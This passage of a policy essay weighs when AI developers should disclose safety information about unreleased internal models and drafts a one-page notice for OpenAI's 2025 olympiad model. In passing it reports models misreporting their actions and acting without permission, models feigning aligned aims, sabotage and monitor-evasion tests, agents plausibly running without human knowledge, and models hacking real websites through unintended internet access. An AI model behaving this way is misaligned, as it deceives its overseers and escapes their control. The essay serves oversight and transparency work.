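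Greenblatt also thinks most of the risk from AI probably comes from models in use inside companies. By the time a card comes out, staff have usually been working with the model for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. A rule tied to release may also lead people to think a model is safe until it is released. Greenblatt worries that this could affect even people who know better, because their work would be organised around the release date.

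A release-based rule also requires no card for a model that is cancelled before release, even if its developer has found safety problems. In a case from September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after finding that it behaved worse than its predecessor, according to Pearl (2026), in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*. The model was not always honest with users about what it had done, and it sometimes pushed ahead without asking permission. The public learned of the problem from a Wall Street Journal report based partly on an interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems. Cancelling the release did, however, protect the people a card is mainly for.

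### Internal deployment

A rule could instead require a report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Of the five triggers, only this one could reliably produce a report before most of the risk begins.

It is hard to say when OpenAI would have had to write a safety report. If the research team's own use of the model triggered the requirement, the report would have been due before the olympiad and would probably have described a weaker model than the one that won gold. If only privileged work triggered it, such as writing training code, the report might never have been due. Outsiders don't know whether the model did such work.

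Greenblatt opposes this trigger too, at least until AI starts to speed up its own development dramatically. The trigger would make the rush worse, since companies start using models internally more often and less formally than they release them. The rule would also get more complicated as training and internal use become harder to separate. A company might train a model, use it for a week, train it further on the results and use it again, and someone would have to decide which of these steps needed a new report.

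Companies would also resist having to reveal unreleased models, particularly if their competitors did not have to. Greenblatt expects less resistance to a rule limited to the cases that matter most. Confidential reports to a regulator, such as California's quarterly summaries, would reduce the resistance further, but the public would have learned nothing from them in July 2025.

### A calendar with a rule for large leads

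Greenblatt would prefer that companies report every quarter, regardless of what they have released. A second-best option would be a deadline some time after each release, such as a month. In either case, a company could release a model before finishing the report, so it would have less reason to rush the report. Greenblatt is not certain about this, and says a new process separate from releases may be too hard to build.

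A quarterly report due on 30 September 2025 would have come 73 days after OpenAI's olympiad announcement. It could also have covered the system that OpenAI entered in the ICPC earlier that month and explained whether it was related to the olympiad model. But a quarterly schedule would still need a separate rule to determine which models the report covers, and if that rule were badly written, a company could comply by describing only its products.

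Greenblatt would therefore add a rule for models that are well ahead of anything the company has released. Greenblatt considers transparency especially important if an internal model is much better on important measures, is clearly better in kind, or is more than a year ahead at the 2025 rate of progress. It is even more important if AI is already very capable in absolute terms, for example if a company's human engineers mostly manage teams of AI agents.

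The olympiad model shows how hard such a lead is to measure. A critic could cite the public models' low scores in MathArena's test, while a company that wanted to avoid reporting could cite Huang and Yang's scaffold, which apparently closed the gap. Measured in time, the lead in contest mathematics was at most about a year, so the model would probably have fallen just short of the "more than a year" test. Greenblatt acknowledges that "way more capable" is tricky to define and that companies could stretch the definition without being brazen.

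Greenblatt also suggests a lower threshold. The quarterly report would cover any model that is non-trivially more capable than the released ones and has been in internal use for longer than a set period. The olympiad model would easily meet the capability condition. If the period were three months and internal use began in July 2025, the model would qualify in October, and the next quarterly report would be due at the end of December. Greenblatt would also let companies delay publication, probably by a few months, to avoid revealing their release plans. The public might then have read about the July model in the spring of 2026.

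Greenblatt accepts delays like this because a company can use results from an earlier model as evidence about a later one, if progress is fairly steady and the company's safeguards have some margin. Ideally, the safeguards should be good enough for any model the company has a reasonable chance of training in the next six months. If progress sped up a lot, that margin would be too small and reports would have to be more frequent.

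This is a sensible way to handle steady progress, but the olympiad result surprised even many of OpenAI's own researchers, according to posts by Noam Brown that Willison reproduces. If they could misjudge a model's mathematical ability by that much a few months ahead, they could also misjudge how much margin its safeguards needed.

Charnock and colleagues propose a schedule that deals better with sudden jumps. Developers would report benchmark scores for internally deployed models at every major update or every 90 days, whichever came sooner. The final push before the olympiad would presumably have counted as a major update. However, the schedule applies only to models that do privileged work, so the olympiad model might have been exempt.

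Another option is to tie disclosure to an absolute level of capability instead of a lead. In *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2024), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo propose that a company tell the public when it first sees a major new capability, as measured by its own safety plan. The company would disclose only that a model had reached the capability, without explaining how, and a government body could make the announcement without naming the company. OpenAI's plan did not track mathematics, so a gold medal by itself would not have required disclosure, but a finding that the same model had reached the High threshold for biology would have.

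### Announcements

The remaining trigger for disclosure is the announcement. Mathematicians have come closest to proposing it, but for a different purpose, which is to get enough information to check and interpret a result.

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026) objects to companies publicising results in press releases and blog posts, often without a research paper or the information that experts need to evaluate them. The International Mathematical Union has endorsed the declaration. In September 2026, an independent group of mathematicians that advises OpenAI went further, asking AI companies to publish the prompts, time and computing cost behind each result and to stop testing hard mathematics problems on private models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI maths release*). The group worried that companies with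 private models would leave other mathematicians behind.

Neither group asked for safety tests. Nobody seems to have defended or rejected, by name, a rule that would make an announcement the trigger for safety disclosure. The argument for one can be reconstructed as follows:

1. A developer that announces a capability has already chosen to reveal it, so it loses less by disclosing more.
2. The announcement affects what the public believes and how competitors behave.
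3. Only the developer can supply the safety facts that the announcement leaves out.
4. A short notice is cheap.

If all four premises hold, a developer that advertises what an unreleased model can do should also publish a short notice about its safety.

**What the developer has already revealed.** Once OpenAI had announced its medal, it would have lost almost nothing by also saying whether it had tested the model for help with weapons. Other safety facts are more sensitive. Charnock and colleagues note that revealing how an internal model is related to a company's public ones may alert competitors to a new pre-training run long before release. This would have been a real drawback in July 2025, because a useful notice would have named the olympiad system's base model, which OpenAI had not disclosed. Details of safeguards can also help people get around them.

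So the first premise is true of only some facts. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving sensitive details to auditors and regulators first and publishing them after a short delay. This would work for the base model, which matters commercially for only a limited time, but less well for weaknesses in monitoring, which a company may need to keep private until it has fixed them.

**Public belief and competitors.** OpenAI clearly wanted people to draw conclusions beyond mathematics. Altman called the olympiad result part of the company's "main push towards general intelligence". A commenter on Redwood Research's blog inferred from the same post that GPT-5 might be significantly behind OpenAI's internal models. When OpenAI (2026) announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, it said the abilities involved would also be useful in biology, engineering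 and medicine. The announcement included a proof, a companion paper by outside mathematicians and success rates at different amounts of computing time, but no safety tests. If a company says a model's skill at proofs may carry over to biology, the public can reasonably ask whether that skill may also help with biological weapons.

Alper and colleagues make nearly the opposite complaint, that companies misleadingly use specific mathematical tasks to measure the general reasoning ability of commercial products. They think people should conclude less from these results. But if a medal makes a model look more capable than it is, a notice that includes disappointing results in other areas would correct that impression, so their complaint also supports disclosure.

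There is less evidence about competitors. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 468*, describes a theoretical paper, *Racing to Ruin*, in which two companies develop a technology and each advance raises the chance of a disaster that destroys both companies' profits. Whether they can slow down together depends mainly on some transparency about the technology and on whether each can regard the other as trustworthy and rational. A medal announcement alone gives a competitor some information about the technology but very little evidence that the developer is trustworthy and rational. It shows that the developer is moving fast but not whether it is being careful, which a safety notice could help show.

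But a simple model of two companies is not evidence about what happened in 2025, and there is no sign that anyone changed plans because OpenAI's announcement lacked safety results. Google was about to announce the same score. Disclosure can also make a race worse. Charnock and colleagues warn that a company may speed up its own research if it learns that a competitor has moved a lot of computing power to internal use. The premise is well supported for public belief but mostly a guess for competitors.

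Outsiders can test a released model. *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* proposes that they do so for every major release that lacks a substantive system card, starting with as few as four existing tests. This could not have worked for the olympiad model, because the public had only its proofs. An independent tester could have produced the missing safety information only if OpenAI had given it access to the model.

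The developer may not have the facts either. If OpenAI never tested the olympiad model for hacking, a disclosure rule could only have made it admit that, though even this would have told outsiders more than they knew. A developer can also be wrong about its own model. Two months after announcing the Erdős result, OpenAI disclosed that internal use of the model behind it had revealed problems its tests had missed. OpenAI did not say whether it knew about these problems on 20 May. If it did not, an honest notice that day could have been falsely reassuring. This is a good reason to require companies to correct a notice when they later learn something important.

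A full system card takes a lot of work to produce. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview was 244 pages long and was the first it had published for a model it was not selling. A one-paragraph notice listing the tests a company had run would take very little work, and OpenAI showed with Astra in August 2026 that it could publish a preliminary safety finding within a day.

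Writing the notice takes far more work if a company has to run new tests first. Google used fifteen experts for one part of its assessment of Deep Think. Charnock and colleagues note that even some standard benchmarks for coding and AI research agents are hard to run reliably and need a lot of computing power. The small team behind OpenAI's olympiad model could not have done all this between the last exam and the closing ceremony. The notice is therefore easy to produce only if "no tests" or "tests not finished" is an acceptable answer. Some companies would give such an answer every time, and their critics could then point out the pattern.

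Greenblatt's objection to rushed work also applies if an announcement triggers disclosure, and a deadline some time after the event would again address it. A one-month deadline would have required OpenAI to publish by 19 August 2025, twelve days after it released GPT-5 and its system card. Much of the work for that card would have been finished, and the same staff could have explained which of its findings they thought also applied to the olympiad model.

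The premises therefore support a fairly modest rule requiring a developer that announces a result to publish what it knows about the model's safety and admit what it does not know.

### Whether the rule would reward silence

A company can avoid an announcement rule by not announcing anything, and the public would then lose valuable information. When OpenAI announced its olympiad result, Brown wrote that people at frontier companies usually know what the best models can do months before anyone else, but that "today, everyone gets to see where the frontier is". He had a point. Without the announcement, outsiders would have had no public evidence that OpenAI's internal models were so far ahead of its products in mathematics, and nobody would have asked about a missing system card. Ball and Kokotajlo's proposal partly supports him, since they think the public benefits from knowing that a capability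 exists even without any details.

On this view, an announcement is already a kind of transparency, and developers should not be discouraged from making one by paperwork. But the public saw only one score in one subject, which was not among the dangerous areas that OpenAI's own safety framework tracked. Ball and Kokotajlo did not think disclosing a capability was enough either. They also wanted companies to publish redacted explanations of why their internal models would not cause a catastrophe.

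The more work the rule requires, the more announcements it would prevent. A gold medal brings a company worldwide publicity and helps it recruit researchers. OpenAI is unlikely to have given that up to avoid writing a paragraph, but it might have done so to avoid a two-month evaluation. The rule would also be most likely to deter companies with alarming test results, because they would have the most to gain from keeping quiet. If the rule caused such a company to hide both its medal and its test results, the public would be worse off than without the rule.

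Companies could also hint at a result without announcing it. OpenAI made its olympiad announcement in posts by its researchers on X, so a rule that covered only official press releases would have missed it. Covering every employee remark would be too broad, and would make people at AI companies less willing to talk about their work. A workable rule might cover specific claims that a company makes, or authorises its staff to make, about what an unreleased model has achieved.

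### The burden on research

Researchers often announce results from unreleased models. A university group that trains a small model to prove theorems should not have to write a weapons assessment before giving a talk. The easiest solution is to cover only the largest developers, as Anthropic's proposal does. Huang and Yang would have been exempt under that limit, and also because they used models that were already public.

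Large companies also publish many results. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers from one unreleased internal model. Requiring a notice for each paper would be ridiculous. Under a rule requiring one notice per model, OpenAI would have had to give only one, in September, when it announced the same model's proof on the Navier–Stokes equations.

That October release also suggests that companies can include information in an announcement when they want to. Constantin reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems, that each result took about three hours of thinking on average at the level of ChatGPT Pro, and that the company published ten summaries of the model's reasoning. It had given no such figures for the olympiad model. A few sentences on safety would have added little to the work of preparing 722 papers.

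It is harder to distinguish an advance from an ordinary result. Companies often include an internal model's score in a research paper for comparison. The rule could be limited to claims that an unreleased model has done something none of the company's publicly available models could do. This would bring back some of the difficulty of measuring a lead, but companies have usually said in their own publicity that the unreleased model is ahead. OpenAI, for example, told the public that it would not release anything with this level of mathematical ability for months.

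### Harmless models and quiet ones

Some advertised models are not dangerous, but their developers would have to publish a notice anyway. For example, a system that can only solve geometry problems is no use to someone planning a cyberattack. The burden is minor, because the notice could explain in two sentences that the system is specialised and has no access to anything else.

Failing to cover a dangerous model is a much more serious mistake. An announcement rule could do this because companies choose which results to announce for their publicity value, and a model that is very good at hacking may never enter a contest. MINT Research (2026) describes the unreleased system involved in the Hugging Face break-in as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model that also took part. The rule would have applied to that system only if OpenAI had advertised something it could do. It would also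 miss an unannounced model that was stolen or that staff were using to train its successor.

This objection has no good reply if an announcement is the only trigger. Such a rule could also repeat the problem that Greenblatt sees in release-based rules, by leading people to think that the models companies talk about are the ones to worry about. An announcement trigger makes more sense as an addition to regular reports that cover internal models, whether or not the public has heard of them. Only those reports, or a rule on internal deployment, could help with a dangerous model that its developer never mentions publicly.

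If Greenblatt's quarterly system had existed in 2025, the first public information about OpenAI's olympiad model would have appeared between September 2025 and the spring of 2026. An announcement rule would have moved that to August 2025 at the latest, a gain of between six weeks and about eight months for a model that may not have been dangerous. Without any such system, the announcement was the only one of the five events that would certainly have led to a document.

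## What a notice about an unreleased model could contain

Nobody seems to have written a template for a safety notice that developers would have to publish within a month of announcing a medal. But in 2026 two groups of researchers proposed what developers should disclose about the models they use internally, and most of their questions also make sense for a contest model.

### Fifteen questions about internal models

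Charnock and colleagues list fifteen questions in four categories. For each category, they weigh what outsiders would learn against the downsides of answering for the developer, and suggest ways to reduce those downsides.

| Category | Main questions | What an outsider learns | Cost to the developer | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Relation to released models; scores on coding and AI research benchmarks; share of internal computing that goes to these models | Speed of internal progress; safety training the model probably had | Reveals research strategy; may provoke rivals; benchmarks take work | Tell auditors first and the public after a short delay; publish summary figures |
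| Usage | Tasks; how long the model works without human steering; share of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews | How much damage an internal accident could do | Reveals working methods; bad publicity if oversight is thin | Short public summary; details for trusted outsiders |
| Safety mitigations | Monitoring and other controls; attempts to defeat them; results of misalignment tests | Whether the protection matches the risk | Shows weak points to attackers | Redacted public account; secure transfer of sensitive documents |
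| Governance | Forbidden uses; who has access; which behaviours the developer watches for and how it would respond | Whether the company manages internal use responsibly | Embarrassment if the rules are weak | Public summary; confidential outside reviews |

The developer could state whether the contest model is a fine-tuned version of a public model, a distilled version (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one), or something new. This is one of the most useful details to include because it helps outsiders guess what safety training the model has had and whether an existing system card is any guide to it.

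Details of safeguards are harder to share. Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model tends to behave, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. A company can publish the principles it trains a model to follow with little risk, but describing what its monitors look for could help an employee, or the model itself, evade them. Letting some outsiders see that description is still worthwhile. David Rein, who works at METR, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

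None of these remedies helps much when the truth would embarrass the company. A confidential report avoids bad publicity, but the regulator who reads it may be as worried as the public would have been. Charnock and colleagues accept this and think finding weaknesses early is worth the discomfort. They also note that pressure to publish can discourage a company from examining its own practices closely. This seems the more serious problem, because weaknesses that nobody looks for will not appear in any report.

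Charnock and colleagues would give priority to four of the fifteen questions, which they think offer a lot of benefit for little burden:

- which worrying behaviours the developer monitors and how it plans to respond
- how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
- what safety measures are in place
- how much of the training pipeline's changes a human expert reviews, and how

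This shortlist is better suited to a model that writes a company's code than to OpenAI's olympiad model, which may never have been used on a training pipeline. It omits what staff use the model for and who has access to it, though both are on the full list. None of the fifteen questions explicitly covers whether the developer has tested the model's ability to help with biological weapons.

### Means, motive and opportunity

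Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues (2026) want developers to argue that a model is safe to use internally, rather than answer a list of questions. Their guide, *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how a company could build this argument, called a safety case, in a form meant to suit regulators in California, New York and the EU.

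The guide covers models that do harm on their own initiative and employees or contractors who misuse, steal or tamper with a model. For both threats, the developer gives evidence about means, motive and opportunity.

A notice could assess the danger that a model sabotages the training of its successor by covering the model's means, motive and opportunity. Evidence about means would include scores on AI research tasks and tests of whether the model can act without its monitors noticing. Evidence about motive would include results from "honeypot" tests, in which the model appears to have an unwatched chance to misbehave, and any odd behaviour that staff had seen in real use, with a deliberately low bar for what counts. Evidence about opportunity would include the model's permissions, the fraction of known bad behaviour its monitors catch, and how often they raise false alarms.

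The means available to a rogue employee are mostly the capabilities that the internal model has and public models lack. The developer would also describe how it vets staff and state how many people can use each version, including versions without the usual refusals.

Evidence about means supports the argument that a model is unable to do harm, so it is the most likely to go out of date. Delaney and colleagues expect motive to matter most in the long run, once models have the skill and access to do harm. Motive is also very hard to measure, because models sometimes only pretend to share their developers' aims.

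Their scheme would probably have covered OpenAI's olympiad model. They treat an unreleased model as being in internal use, whether or not it does privileged work, and the scheme applies if the model is riskier than anything the developer has released. A model can be riskier because it is more capable, has fewer safeguards, or was trained in a new way that makes misalignment harder to rule out. A developer whose earlier safety case no longer held would have 14 days to submit a new one. If little had changed, the developer's quarterly report could mostly reaffirm the existing safety case.

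Charnock and colleagues' questions are meant for both public and confidential documents, whereas Delaney and colleagues' full report goes to a regulator and the public gets a redacted summary. Evidence about rogue employees goes in a separate confidential annex. The developer must also present the strongest objections to its conclusion and explain any evidence it leaves out.

This scheme has two weak points, at least for a contest model. The developer only has to argue that internal use adds no meaningful risk beyond that of publicly available AI systems, and if a rival releases something dangerous, every private model looks safer by comparison. Charnock and colleagues worry that a company could similarly excuse its own weak governance by pointing to a competitor's.

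Delaney and colleagues also leave out hackers who act without inside help, reasoning that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one. But theft may be the main danger from a contest model, so a notice needs a separate line on how the company protects the weights.

### What to publish and what to keep confidential

If a developer tests whether an unreleased model can help with biological weapons, the public needs to know that the test took place, which version the developer tested, and whether the model crossed a threshold. A regulator also needs the scores and the safeguards to decide whether to step in. An outside evaluator needs the questions and answers, or the model itself, to judge whether the test was any good. If those answers contain working advice, nobody should publish them, even after a delay.

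Trade secrets are a weaker reason to withhold information, because most of them lose their value within months. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company publishes its risk reports with redactions to protect details such as its training methods and the organisations it works with. Redacting a training method seems reasonable, but trade secrecy would be a poor reason to withhold the fact that a model had failed a safety test.

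Security details remain sensitive as long as a system is in use. Delaney and colleagues compare their confidential annex to penetration-testing reports, which companies rarely publish because an attacker could use them to find weaknesses. They add that a company deciding what to redact should consider whether a misbehaving AI system might read the report.

A regulator may be able to punish a false statement but, as in California, may see only summaries. An evaluator can see much more if the company agrees. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it received five passages omitted from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. In a pilot exercise in early 2026, it also had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). An evaluator with confidential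 access can still publish substantive findings. After the pilot, METR concluded publicly that agents inside AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to set up a small group of agents running without human knowledge.

A developer can tell readers whether confidential material matters without disclosing it. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) includes a one-sentence statement that, except where noted, METR had redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions. Anthropic gave the redacted parts of its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview to an internal stress-testing team and other technical staff, and planned to show them to some outside reviewers. It asked all of them to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate. Describing either step would add only a line to a notice.

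### A notice for OpenAI's olympiad model

Willison reproduces most of what OpenAI had made public by the end of July 2025, and a comment on Redwood Research's blog quotes Altman saying that OpenAI would use the new techniques in future models. A one-page notice with those facts filled in would look like this.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Developer | OpenAI |
| Name and version of the model | Not disclosed |
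| Announced result | 35 of 42 points on the 2025 IMO problems; problems 1 to 5 solved |
| Conditions | Two sessions of 4.5 hours; no tools or internet; hours of thinking |
| Grading | Three former IMO medallists, unanimous; proofs public |
| Number of attempts and computing cost | Not disclosed |
| Relation to released models | Separate from GPT-5; same reinforcement learning system as ChatGPT Agent; techniques intended for future models |
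| Base model | Not disclosed |
| Biological and chemical weapons tests: done or not, and result | Not disclosed |
| Hacking tests: done or not, and result | Not disclosed |
| AI self-improvement tests: done or not, and result | Not disclosed |
| Tests of honesty and other behaviour | Not disclosed |
| Decision under the Preparedness Framework | Not disclosed |
| Internal uses | Not disclosed |
| Tools and network access outside the contest | Not disclosed |
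| Public access | None |
| Staff and outside testers with access | Not disclosed |
| Monitoring, and protection of the weights | Not disclosed |
| Release plan | Nothing with this level of mathematical ability for "several months" |
| Date or event for a full system card | Not disclosed |

Thirteen of the twenty lines are blank, including every line about safety tests or safeguards. OpenAI could have filled in several of them in a few words without helping a competitor or an attacker.

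Anthropic later gave some of this information about Model 2, an internal model it did not plan to release, in a risk report published on 14 August 2026. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) described Model 2 as more capable than Claude Mythos 5. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that staff used both models "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of many exploratory versions it trains without intending to release them. OpenAI could have described its olympiad model in much the same way.

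Anthropic also disclosed that it was less confident in its assessment of Model 2 than in earlier assessments, because its most concrete tests no longer registered improvements. A company has little commercial reason to volunteer this, but it is very useful to readers deciding how far to trust the conclusion. However, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the information covered events only up to 15 July, and doubts that a month's delay is still acceptable at the current rate of progress.

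### Which lines would matter

The lines on internal uses and network access would probably have changed readers' views of the olympiad model the most. If OpenAI had written that engineers were using the model to change training code, readers would have had good reason to ask for a full safety case. A bad result on the weapons line would have mattered mainly if someone stole the model, so readers would have needed the security line as well.

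OpenAI could also have filled in almost every blank line with phrases too vague to inform anyone. "Research purposes" would describe both three people working on olympiad problems and thousands of agents in a hacking test. "A small number of staff" was true of the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. "Appropriate safeguards" would not identify any particular safeguard.

Asking for numbers makes a notice more informative. Charnock and colleagues ask roughly how many employees have access, and whether a model typically runs without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days. Delaney and colleagues request the detection rate of monitoring, which is much more informative than a statement that monitoring exists. Mowshowitz points out that models in one Anthropic evaluation had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic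 noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records, so before then it could have written "we monitor our models" in good faith.

Test scores can also mislead, depending on which ones a developer reports. According to Mowshowitz, Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's general capability index, which he equates to about a month of progress. On a test of how well it could substitute for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5. A company could report the first result to play down its lead or the second to impress investors. A notice should therefore include the result most relevant to each danger and the developer's conclusion about whether the model crossed the developer's own threshold. Without that conclusion, the scores may be useless. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who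 read OpenAI's published biology results for o1-preview and still could not tell whether the model met the company's definition of high risk.

A developer can legitimately leave a line of the notice blank if it explains why. Delaney and colleagues give the example of METR's assessment of GPT-5, in which METR skipped some sabotage tests and said that the model's limited ability to act as an agent made them unnecessary. OpenAI could have written that it ran no hacking tests because the olympiad model had no tools. Critics would then have had a specific reason to dispute, for example by replying that someone might give the model tools later.

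The line on the full system card is the easiest to evade. A card promised "on release" may never appear, because OpenAI might never release that particular model, and a later card need not mention it. The notice should give a date by which the company will publish either a card or an explanation of what happened to the model, including whether it has been retired or used to build something else.

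The public could check only a few of these lines. Mathematicians could read the proofs, and anyone could wait to see whether OpenAI kept to its release plan. An evaluator with access to the model could rerun the weapons and hacking tests and inspect records of internal use, but would depend on the company to provide all the records. Employees would know if the lines on uses and access were false.

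Charnock and colleagues think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record can later be used against them. This argument is fairly convincing for outright lies, particularly now that California can fine a large developer for some of them, but less so for vague answers, which nobody can prove false.

Outside checking would therefore add a lot to such a notice, and in July 2025 it would not have required a new arrangement. METR had access to GPT-5 for three weeks before its release on 7 August, so METR was probably already working on it when OpenAI announced the medal, and OpenAI could have asked METR to check the one-page notice as well.
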